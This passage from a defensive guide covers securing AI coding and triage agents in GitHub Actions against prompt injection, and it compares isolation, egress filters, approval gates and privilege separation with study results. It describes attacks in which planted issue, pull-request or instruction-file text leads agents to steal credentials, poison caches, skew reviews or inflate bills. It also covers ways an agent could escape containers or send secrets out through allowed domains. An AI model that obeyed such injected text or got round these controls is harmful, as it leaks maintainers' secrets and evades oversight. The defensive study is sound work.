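The rule restricts cache writes based on who can trigger the event, which leaves a gap for AI agents. Outsiders can't trigger `schedule` or `workflow_dispatch`, so runs on those events can still write to the cache. But a nightly triage agent reads outsiders' issues, and if it has a shell, one of those issues might get it to poison the cache. Maintainers can change a job's cache access with the `cache-mode` setting. GitHub describes using it to restore write access, so a maintainer would have to check whether it can also remove write access from a scheduled agent.

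A more reliable precaution is for the release workflow not to restore any caches. Releases then take longer to build, but most projects release far less often than they run tests.

Anyone who can open a pull request can read the caches of the branch it targets, so a cached folder should never contain a saved login.

### Between the agent and the rest of its job

A new machine still contains everything the current job puts on it. GitHub warns that an agent with a shell can read workflow logs, SSH keys and information about running processes, as well as the job's own tokens and keys. The agent can also interfere with the servers that provide its tools.

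Moving unrelated work to another job removes much of this, but the agent's own job usually still has the model API key, a GitHub token and perhaps credentials for outside tools.

GitHub Agentic Workflows keeps these out of the agent's container. Besides the proxy that holds the model's key, two other trusted components run in containers of their own:

- The firewall controls which outside addresses the agent can contact.

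- The MCP gateway holds the credentials for the agent's tools and starts each tool server in a container of its own.

Installing compilers and other tools again inside the agent's container would repeat the setup work, and the firewall would have to allow more download sites. GitHub makes the runner's existing copies available in three steps:

1. It mounts the runner's file system inside the container as a read-only folder called `/host`.
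2. It covers selected folders with empty ones that exist only in memory.
3. It starts the agent in a chroot jail, which makes `/host` appear to be the top of the file system.

The agent can then run Python, for example, from its usual location but can't alter it.

GitHub's two accounts of this setup differ on which files the agent can change. *Under the hood* describes the whole file system as read-only. *Security Architecture* describes a mode in which only some system folders are read-only, and the agent can write to `/tmp` and the home folder, where programs often save logins. A maintainer should therefore avoid logging in to a package registry or cloud service earlier in the agent's job, even though the container might hide the login.

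This isolation is weaker than that of a separate virtual machine because all the containers share the operating system kernel. A flaw in the kernel or the container software could let the agent escape its container. GitHub acknowledges this, and its threat model excludes covert channels (hidden ways of passing information between components). GitHub also warns against relying on the model proxy to distinguish the agent from other code in the same container. If the agent runs a contributor's tests, those tests may be able to use the model at the project's expense.

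Isolation can also break the agent. GitHub says many coding agents expect full access to the machine and stop working in a simple container, so it offers the chroot mode.

Adding `container:` to an ordinary workflow doesn't provide the same protection. It puts the job's steps in one container, so the agent still shares files with the steps around it. A maintainer building something similar needs a separate container for the agent, with access to the project folder and little else. That container must not have access to the Docker socket, because the agent could use the socket to start another container without the restrictions.

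Disposable runners and outbound network filters probably aren't worth the effort for an agent that only applies labels. Even without them, an agent with no shell, in a job with no unrelated credentials, can find little that would help an attacker.

### Between the runner and the internet

By default, GitHub-hosted runners can contact any address on the internet, so an agent that finds a key can send it to an attacker's server with a single command. An outbound network filter limits which outside addresses the runner can contact.

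Most filters use a list of allowed domains. In Agentic Workflows, the list looks like this:

```yaml
network:
  allowed:
    - defaults
    - python
    - "api.example.com"
```

`defaults` allows basic infrastructure, `python` allows the main Python package sites, and the last line allows one more site. GitHub sends the agent's web traffic through a proxy, which blocks requests to any domain that isn't on the list. In strict mode, which is the default, maintainers can't use wildcards to allow whole groups of domains.

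GitHub also uses this list to filter the text the agent reads. If an issue links to a site that isn't on the list, the agent sees "(redacted)" instead of the address. This removes some dangerous links but can also remove useful ones, such as a link to an error log.

Filtering by domain is difficult because network equipment uses IP addresses, and a large site may have many. The runner provider Depot found that two consecutive lookups of `api.github.com` could return different addresses, so its filter might approve one and then block the next. Depot solved this by looking up each listed domain and recording the answer on the runner, so that later lookups return the same address (Batista, 2025, *Now available*).

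#### From observing to blocking

Few maintainers know every site their workflows contact. They can find out by running the filter in a mode that only records traffic, then use the results to list the allowed sites and start blocking the rest.

Harden-Runner, made by the security company StepSecurity, works this way. A maintainer adds it as the first step of a job:

```yaml
steps:
  - uses: step-security/harden-runner@v2.20.0
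    with:
      egress-policy: block
      allowed-endpoints: >
        github.com:443
        api.github.com:443
        api.anthropic.com:443
```

A real list usually needs more entries, such as package registries. Kurmi (2026), in *Harden-Runner Block Mode Now Available for macOS and Windows GitHub-Hosted Runners*, recommends starting with `egress-policy: audit`. Harden-Runner then suggests a list based on the traffic it recorded. On GitHub-hosted runners, blocking worked only on Linux until version 2.20.0 added macOS and Windows in July 2026.

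Observing traffic before blocking it works well for ordinary builds, which contact much the same sites every time. An agent is less predictable. It might handle a hundred bug reports without opening a library's documentation, then need it for the next one. If a project starts blocking too early, the agent may fail on unusual bugs, where help is often most useful.

The recorded traffic may also include an attack. If an unfamiliar domain appears in one run out of 200, the maintainer should find out why before allowing it.

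#### Filters inside and outside the runner

The filter's location matters because an agent may be able to get administrator rights. On GitHub's Linux machines, a job can normally use `sudo` without a password to get them. Batista warns that any process with these rights can change Depot's filter rules.

Namespace, another company that rents out runners, has a similar product, and larger organisations can also filter traffic through a private network on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The main options compare as follows:

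| Filter | Where it runs | Could an agent with administrator rights turn it off? | Where it's available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harden-Runner | On the runner, as a step in the job | Possibly | GitHub's Linux, macOS and Windows machines |
| Agentic Workflows firewall | On the runner, outside the agent's container | Not without escaping the container | Agentic Workflows |
| Depot | On the runner | Yes | Depot's Linux runners |
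| Namespace | Set in the runner's profile | Unclear | Namespace's Linux runners |
| Azure private network | Outside the runner | No, unless it can also change the Azure settings | GitHub Team and Enterprise accounts |
| GitHub's native firewall | Outside the runner | No, according to GitHub | No public preview found by early December 2026 |

If the filter runs on the same machine as the agent, the maintainer should remove the agent's administrator rights before the agent starts. The agent shouldn't have access to Docker either, because control of Docker can be equivalent to having administrator rights.

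The Agentic Workflows firewall handles part of this itself. It sets the network rules, drops its own permission to change them, and then starts the agent. Even an agent with administrator rights inside its container shouldn't be able to change the machine's rules.

Harden-Runner also protects only the jobs that include it. Kurmi illustrates the value of blocking outbound traffic with two campaigns, reporting that Megalodon stole secrets across 5,500 public repositories and that GhostAction stole more than 3,000 secrets through malicious workflows. But an attacker who can add a workflow to the repository can leave out the Harden-Runner step. This matters less for an agent that starts on an outsider's issue, because GitHub takes the workflow file from the default branch.

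With Namespace, the maintainer lists the allowed domains in the runner's profile, and the company adds the ones needed for GitHub. In *Protecting Your Workloads with Egress Filtering*, Chase describes a dashboard that groups requests by domain and shows which ones the filter blocked. Chase doesn't explain whether an administrator on the runner could change the filter, so a project relying on the filter should ask.

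Azure private networking puts GitHub-hosted runners inside a network that the customer controls. GitHub (2024) explains that the network's existing firewall rules then apply to the runners automatically. The same connection can give a runner access to private databases and other internal systems, so an agent that reads outsiders' text should have a separate network with nothing valuable on it. TechTarget's *GitHub Actions-hosted runners tie in Azure private networks* reports that the feature is for Team and Enterprise accounts, which rules it out for many volunteer projects.

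#### GitHub's planned firewall

GitHub announced a native egress firewall for the runners it hosts in March 2026. The firewall would run outside the runner's virtual machine, so an attacker with full control of the runner couldn't change it. Organisations would be able to restrict domains, IP addresses, types of web request and encryption settings.

It should also make observation easier, because GitHub plans to record which workflow run, job, step and command made each request. A maintainer who found an unfamiliar domain could then see whether the request came from a package installer or from a command that the agent chose.

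GitHub planned a public preview of its firewall in six to nine months, or between late September and late December 2026. There was no sign of one by early December. GitHub still has a few weeks to meet that target, but it released its preview of lockfiles, from the same roadmap, a few weeks late. The roadmap also doesn't specify which plans will include the firewall, so a project that needs a filter now is better off using one of the existing products.

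### What a filter has to let through

The agent needs to reach GitHub and the model provider, so the network filter has to allow both. A domain filter can't block a comment containing a stolen key while allowing one containing a bug report, because both go to `github.com`. On a public project, an attacker can then read the key by opening the issue.

Even with a separate write job, the project has to screen the agent's answer for secrets, because that job posts it from another machine.

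Wang and colleagues confirmed 496 flaws, of which only 4 led to outbound network traffic and 391 could lead to a change on GitHub. The count of 4 probably understates the value of a filter, because many of the flaws involved commands, and an agent that can run commands can often contact the internet too. Still, in many of these workflows an attacker could publish information in a way that no network filter would block.

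Other allowed sites can also receive stolen data. Depot's sample list for a software build includes `storage.googleapis.com`, which the build needs for downloads. Any Google Cloud customer, including an attacker, can store files there. GitHub's native firewall would restrict the types of request, which could help by blocking uploads. But a download request can still carry a short secret in its URL.

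Package registries create the opposite problem, because a filter that allows one also lets in its harmful packages. Chase describes an attacker who took over an Axios maintainer's npm account and published two compromised versions of the JavaScript library. Installing them ran hidden code that downloaded another program from a malicious address. A filter could have blocked that download, but it would usually have let the compromised library through, because most JavaScript projects have to allow npm.

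GitHub's package firewall, which is separate from its planned egress firewall, checks packages before they reach a runner or coding agent. GitHub released a public preview on 20 October (GitHub, 2026). Administrators can block packages with known malware or delay the installation of new versions. The package firewall currently supports only npm and requires GitHub Enterprise Cloud.

An outbound network filter blocks the easiest ways to send data out of a job, and it can stop an attacker's program from downloading further instructions. Chase argues that with a filter in place, a compromised dependency "has nowhere to send what it collects", but that is too strong because the job still has to communicate with GitHub.

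Outbound filters are more useful for private repositories, where a stranger can't read the agent's comments. An attacker would have to find another route through an allowed site to get data out. The filters also have more to protect, because the code itself is confidential.

### Time, money and broken builds

The most common problem with a filter is that it makes runs fail. This can happen when a package site starts using a new domain for downloads, or when the project adds a dependency from a site that isn't on the list. The error often looks like an ordinary network problem, so a maintainer can spend an hour on it before checking the filter. Depot's filter also doesn't work alongside Tailscale, a tool for connecting to private networks.

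Chase expects most allowlists to be short and stable. That is plausible for an agent that reviews code with a fixed set of tools, but an agent that looks things up on the web needs a much longer list or has to work without some sources. Whoever approves changes needs time to check them, because adding every blocked domain to make the errors stop would soon leave a filter that allows almost everything.

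A filter left in its default mode blocks nothing. Depot's *Use egress filters for GitHub Actions runners* explains that the company's runners allow all outbound connections until the customer changes the default rule. Harden-Runner's audit mode doesn't block anything either, so it can help investigate the theft of a key afterwards but can't prevent it.

Disposable machines and extra containers take time to start, and GitHub's descriptions of Agentic Workflows give no figure for how long. The delay probably matters little for a code review that takes several minutes, but it may be noticeable in a labeller that finishes in seconds.

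Reinstalling dependencies on every new machine can take longer than starting the machine, and the cache reduces that time. GitHub includes 10 GB of cache storage per repository. A project that raises the limit pays $2.80 a month if it uses 50 GB and $69.30 if it uses 1,000 GB.

GitHub's standard runners are free for public repositories. For paid use, GitHub cut prices by up to 39% in January 2026. It also postponed a planned charge of $0.002 a minute for self-hosted runners. At that rate, a thousand ten-minute agent runs would have cost $20, so the owner's time would usually have been the larger expense.

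A small public project that runs an agent with a shell can get most of this protection from Agentic Workflows on GitHub's machines, without building the containers or firewall. If it prefers another agent, Harden-Runner in blocking mode is a reasonable choice, provided the agent has no administrator rights. A company that needs the agent to reach private systems has a harder problem, because the filter would have to allow access to the systems it is supposed to protect. A separate job without an agent should collect information from those systems and pass on only what the agent needs.

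## How much does each control reduce attacks, and what does it cost?

Isbarov and colleagues compared several defences on real GitHub workflows. They ran nine attacks and five ordinary review tasks five times each on every configuration.

Six of the nine attacks used instruction files: a credential theft and a manipulated review for each of Claude, Codex and Gemini. The other three were in the pull request's description: a credential theft, a manipulated review and an attempt to inflate the bill. The ordinary tasks included finding vulnerable code, missing tests and outdated documentation.

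| Defence | Tasks completed (of 5) | Attacks still succeeding (of 9) | What still succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 | Everything |
| `persist-credentials: false` | 5 | 6 | Four manipulated reviews, theft of the Gemini key, the inflated bill |
| Restricted tools | 4 | 5 | Four manipulated reviews, the inflated bill |
| Markdown files removed | 4 | 3 | All three attacks in the description |
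| Author filter | 4 | 0 | Nothing in this set |
| Advisory-only permissions | 4 | 9 | Everything |
| `persist-credentials: false`, restricted tools and Markdown removal together | 4 | 2 | The manipulated review through the description, the inflated bill |
| Those three plus the author filter | 3 | 0 | Nothing in this set |

### Why each defence scored as it did

**`persist-credentials: false`** stops three thefts because the checkout step no longer leaves a copy of the GITHUB_TOKEN for the agent to find. It doesn't protect the Gemini key, which is in the memory of the program that runs the agent. A review agent loses nothing with this setting because it only reads code that is already on the runner.

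**Restricting the agent's tools** stops all four credential thefts, since each needs a shell command. It doesn't stop an attacker from manipulating the agent into leaving something out of a review, since that takes no tools. The task that failed under this restriction needed a shell.

**Removing Markdown files** stops all six instruction-file attacks but has no effect on the description.

Combining these three defences still breaks only one task, so restricting tools and removing Markdown probably broke the same one. The defences also partly overlap in the attacks they stop. Judging by the individual results, `persist-credentials: false` and Markdown removal should leave the same two attacks even without restricting tools. Isbarov and colleagues didn't test that pair, and it would depend heavily on the filter catching every instruction file. Removing the shell is a sensible backup if the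 agent doesn't need one.

**The author filter** scores zero because every attacker in the set is an outsider and the filter doesn't run the agent for outsiders. It would not stop an attack from a trusted person's account or a harmful instruction file that was already merged. The filter loses one task in five here, but the loss in a real project depends on how much of its work comes from outsiders. If they send 80% of the pull requests, the filter removes automatic review from 80% of them.

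**Advisory-only permissions** let the agent comment but not merge. All nine attacks still succeed because the theft, the missing finding or the charge happens before anyone decides whether to merge. Counting all nine as successes somewhat understates the control's value, since a person can still catch the flaw before it reaches the main branch, although that person has just read a review that didn't mention it.

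### Why these fractions aren't attack rates

Removing Markdown stopped six of the nine attacks because those six used Markdown files. If only three had used Markdown files and the other six had used descriptions, it would have stopped a third, so the result doesn't show that removing Markdown stops two thirds of attacks in general.

The researchers also started with nine attacks that all succeeded without a defence, whereas many real attempts would fail because the model would refuse. But a real attacker could change an attack after meeting a defence, for example by using a configuration file that isn't Markdown.

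The count weights all attacks equally, so a stolen key matters as much as a bill for about a dollar. The figures for completed tasks are just as rough. Even if the five tasks were a random sample of a reviewer's work, completing four would be consistent with a true completion rate of about 38% to 96%.

The table is most useful for seeing which kinds of attack each defence can affect. That information follows from how the defences work, so it should be more reliable than the fractions.

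### What the billing attack costs

The attacker pads a pull request's description to GitHub's length limit and asks for a very long answer. For Claude Opus 4.7, the description is about 22,100 tokens, which cost $0.11 at $5 per million. An answer of 32,000 tokens, the maximum in the test, costs $0.80 at $25 per million.

That makes $0.91, but the run cost $1.11 because Claude Code Action resends the conversation so far to the model at every turn, so the project pays for the description several times. A refused run costs $0.32, all of it for input. A hundred pull requests therefore cost between $32 and $111. If the workflow runs again after every push, the attacker can reach the same total with fewer pull requests.

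This attack asks for a thorough answer, which doesn't look malicious. It worked against Opus 4.7 in all five runs, although the model resisted every other attack in the main comparison.

| Control | Effect on the bill |
|---|---|
| Author filter or caller check | No model charge for pull requests from people it excludes |
| Approval before the run | A charge only for runs that someone approves |
| Limit on the length of the description | Reduces the input charge |
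| Limit on the length of the answer | Reduces the output charge, which is most of the $1.11 |
| Monthly spending limit | Caps the total, but an attacker can use it up and leave the project without reviews |
| `persist-credentials: false`, restricted tools, Markdown removal, advisory-only permissions | None |

Length limits can greatly reduce the cost of an attack. If the workflow rejects descriptions over 8,000 characters and limits answers to 4,000 tokens, the same attack would cost roughly $0.14 per pull request, or $14 for a hundred. The workflow also needs to limit the size of the code change, because an attacker could put the padding there instead. Some large but genuine pull requests would then get no automatic review.

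An outsider could also disable a reviewer by repeatedly submitting material that breaks the model provider's content rules until the provider suspends the project's key. Isbarov and colleagues describe this attack but chose not to test it for legal and ethical reasons. Using a separate key for each repository would limit the disruption to the targeted repository.

### Approval by a person

GitInject did not test approval gates, separate write jobs, isolated runners or network filters. Most available measurements of these controls come from other settings, such as email assistants and agents on a developer's own computer.

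The closest measurement of human approval is in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 80 volunteers approved or denied requests from an agent that handled email, documents or purchases. Each volunteer saw one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
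|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two interfaces could be due to chance. Giving people more information produced the larger improvement, which supports showing approvers the raw text and the exact commit. But even with the best interface, people approved about one in four unsafe requests.

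Maintainers could do worse than the study's participants, because half of the requests in the study were unsafe and almost none of the requests maintainers see are. Maintainers may also become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review in reviewers' earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest.

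The agents' code may have improved, so the higher approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers became careless. The drop in comments makes carelessness more plausible, especially as the approval rate for human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period. The median wait for a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because reviewers had longer queues.

Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. This is a reason to request approval only for actions that matter.

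### Separate write jobs

There is better evidence for separating the part that reads untrusted text from the part that acts. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) tested this with 649 malicious emails that had fooled a single email agent. The test split the work between a reader that couldn't send email and an actor that never saw the original messages.

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded (of 649) |
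|---|---|
| One agent | 649 |
| One agent, with its summary in a fixed JSON format | 92 |
| Separate reader and actor | 2 |
| Separate reader and actor, with the fixed format | 0 |

Separation accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks. The fixed format still had room for free text, and 63.7% of the reader's summaries in the full setup contained some of the injected content. Cheng and Tsao didn't test attacks written to survive the handover, so a determined attacker's success rate is probably above zero.

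A write job for labels is stricter than this because it contains no AI and accepts only labels on its list. The result should therefore apply well to labelling, but not to comments, because the write job could publish the injected text in a comment.

Separation can have serious drawbacks for coding agents. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) tested a bug-fixing agent on 180 real bug reports. In the protected version, one agent read the report and could pass only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from fixed lists to a second agent, which wrote the fix without seeing the report. The first agent could give a file, a range of lines and a type of bug, for example, but couldn't describe the bug in words.

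The attack was an instruction to create an extra file. It succeeded 98.9% of the time against the ordinary agent and never against the protected one. But the protected agent fixed 45.0% of the bugs, down from 68.3%, or about 42 fewer out of 180. A false report could still send the second agent to the wrong part of the code.

The same approach had no measurable downside in scheduling meetings, where the agent mainly needed a list of possible times. Labelling is more like scheduling than bug fixing because the write job needs only a short answer from a fixed list.

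### Isolated runners and network filters

No comparable test shows how much a disposable CI runner reduces prompt-injection attacks. The case for it rests on reasoning and past incidents.

Isolation shouldn't depend on a list of permitted commands, as a test on developers' machines shows. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) tried 74 attacks by a coding agent that an attacker already controlled. All 74 worked without a defence, and an allowlist with a command sandbox stopped only eight. In eight of the successful attacks, the agent planted files that did harm when the developer later ran them outside the sandbox. A disposable runner would delete such files, unless they left the machine in a patch, an artifact or a cache.

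This result and GitInject's much better one for restricted tools come from tests that measured different things. GitInject removed the shell and tried a few specific thefts. In the other test, the agent could still run programs, and the attacks included ways around the rules.

There is also little evidence on network filters. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists only one paper on controlling outbound traffic, and that paper's design filters messages between agents. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports a more relevant experiment, in which a small coding agent worked on 18 attack tasks and 12 ordinary tasks, twice each.

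| Setup | Attack runs that did harm (of 36) | Ordinary runs completed (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| No added restrictions | 12 | 24 |
| No network, and protected files read-only | 0 | 12 |
| The same, but a separate program sends requests to an approved service | 4 | 24 |
| The same, with a check for lines copied from the secret file | 2 | 24 |

Cutting off network access broke every ordinary task that needed it. Allowing access to the approved service fixed those tasks but also let the agent send secrets to it. The check for copied lines missed an attack that sent a secret's value without the name before it in the file.

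The network restriction alone doesn't explain the zero, since half of the 12 harmful runs with no added restrictions changed protected files. The experiment also used only one model, and the researchers wrote the tasks themselves. Still, it supports the main objection to domain filters in CI, which is that an allowed site can also receive secrets.

Singh and Srinivasa also tried a rule that allowed only one public message, in a few exact forms. It blocked both attack runs, but it also blocked both ordinary runs because the agent had written a line break differently. A looser version allowed the ordinary messages and still blocked the attacks. A maintainer writing checks for a write job should test them on real answers first, or harmless formatting differences may cause most of the failures.

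### Which controls to add first

This ranking is based on how much each control is likely to reduce attacks compared with what the project gives up to use it. It applies to a public project whose agent reads text written by outsiders.

| Control | Evidence that it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. `persist-credentials: false` | CI test: stopped 3 of 9 attacks | None in the test |
| 2. A read-only token and no unrelated secrets | Reasoning and past incidents | Some setup |
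| 3. GitHub's disposable machines | Reasoning and past incidents | None for most public projects |
| 4. A write job that checks the agent's answer | Tests outside CI: few or no attacks succeeded | Little for labels, but a lot for code fixes |
| 5. Instruction files only from the default branch | CI test of a cruder version, Markdown removal: stopped 6 of 9 | The agent may use old guidance |
| 6. No shell | CI test: stopped 4 of 9 | Tasks that have to run code |
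| 7. Length and spending limits | Arithmetic | Some long contributions get no review |
| 8. No permission to approve or merge | CI test: stopped 0 of 9, but leaves the merge to a person | Automatic merging |
| 9. Caller check or author filter | CI test of an author filter: stopped 9 of 9, all from outsiders | Outsiders get no automatic service |
| 10. Approval before the run | Test outside CI: people refused 45% to 76% of unsafe requests | Waiting and maintainers' attention |
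| 11. Network filter | Small test outside CI, with mixed results | Broken runs and upkeep |

The caller check is low on the list because it often removes the service the maintainers wanted, but it should rank near the top for an agent that can push code. A network filter also ranks higher when the code is private.

A ready-made product can supply many of these controls, but the maintainer still has to configure them well. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes GitLost, a demonstration that Noma Security disclosed in July 2026. It used a public issue to manipulate an agent in GitHub's own product, which has most of these controls. The workflow could read the owner's private repositories and post public comments, so an attacker could use it to leak private data.

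### A small public project that wants issue labels

Suppose two volunteers run a project that gets 20 issues a week. They want a label on each issue as soon as it arrives, including issues from strangers.

A project can let the `issues` event start the labelling job without a caller check or approval. The model gets only the issue's text and a list of four labels, with no shell, other tools or repository access. GitHub's AI Inference action can do this if the project adds a write job like the one in the earlier labelling example. If the workflow doesn't check out code, `persist-credentials` doesn't matter.

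The model's API key should have a low spending limit. If the workflow sends only the first 6,000 characters of each issue and limits the answer to 200 tokens, labeling an issue would cost about $0.015 with Opus 4.7. A $10 monthly limit would cover more than 600 issues, or many more with a cheaper model.

The remaining risk is a wrong label, or no labels for the rest of the month if someone uses up the budget.

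Most of the inconvenience falls on the volunteers, who spend an afternoon on setup and make occasional corrections. People who begin a report with a long error log may get worse labels, because the useful description comes after the part the model reads.

### A large public project that wants reviews of fork pull requests

A larger project might get 200 pull requests from forks each month. Its maintainers want help reviewing them, but an author filter would exclude the people whose code needs review.

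Letting maintainers start the agent with a comment command is a good compromise. The workflow checks the commenter's permission with a live query and ties the request to one commit. It then gives the agent the project's default branch and the proposed change as a diff. The agent has a read-only token, no shell and no saved checkout credentials. Ordinary tests run separately without secrets, and a job with write access posts the review as a comment that can't count as an approval.

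The main remaining risk is that an attacker manipulates the agent's review. In GitInject, an attack that did this through the pull request description still worked with `persist-credentials: false`, restricted tools and Markdown removal all in place. In the main comparison, that attack succeeded against GPT-4o mini and two of the three Gemini models but failed against the other six models. Choosing a model with a good record therefore helps, but a maintainer should still read any change to security code, whatever the agent found.

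Maintainers who spend two minutes checking each of 200 pull requests before requesting an agent review will spend 6 hours and 40 minutes a month. They could reduce this to two hours by reserving the agent for the 60 longest changes, though contributors with small changes may then get only a human review. Either way, contributors have to wait for a maintainer to comment before the agent runs.

Projects that still want instant reviews can run an unprivileged `pull_request` workflow followed by a privileged one, with the same restrictions on the agent. This saves maintainers' time, but the project must accept more manipulated reviews and set firm limits on length and spending.

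### A company's private repository

Strangers can't open issues in a company's private repository, but their text can still get in. An employee might paste in a customer's bug report, or a bot might open a pull request containing a dependency's release notes. Contractors may also have access to only some repositories.

Integrity filtering wouldn't screen out the customer's report, because it treats everything in a private repository as approved.

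The company should start by giving the agent a token for only one repository because, as GitLost shows, an agent that can read several can copy private code from one to another. The job that runs the agent should have no cloud or deployment credentials, and the write job should not be able to post anywhere public.

Administrators can decide centrally who may start the agent. GitHub lets them apply execution rules across an enterprise and target repositories by custom properties, so they could mark every repository that runs an agent and apply a stricter rule to those. This would block few legitimate users because most are employees.

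A network filter is worth the effort. It should block everything except GitHub, the model provider and a few package sites, and it should run outside the agent's machine if possible. On a company's own machines, each agent run needs a fresh runner that can't reach the rest of the internal network.

An attacker could still send code out through an allowed site, and a compromised employee account would pass the caller check. Developers bear much of the inconvenience because their runs will sometimes fail when a tool contacts a new address. The team that manages the filter has to investigate those failures.
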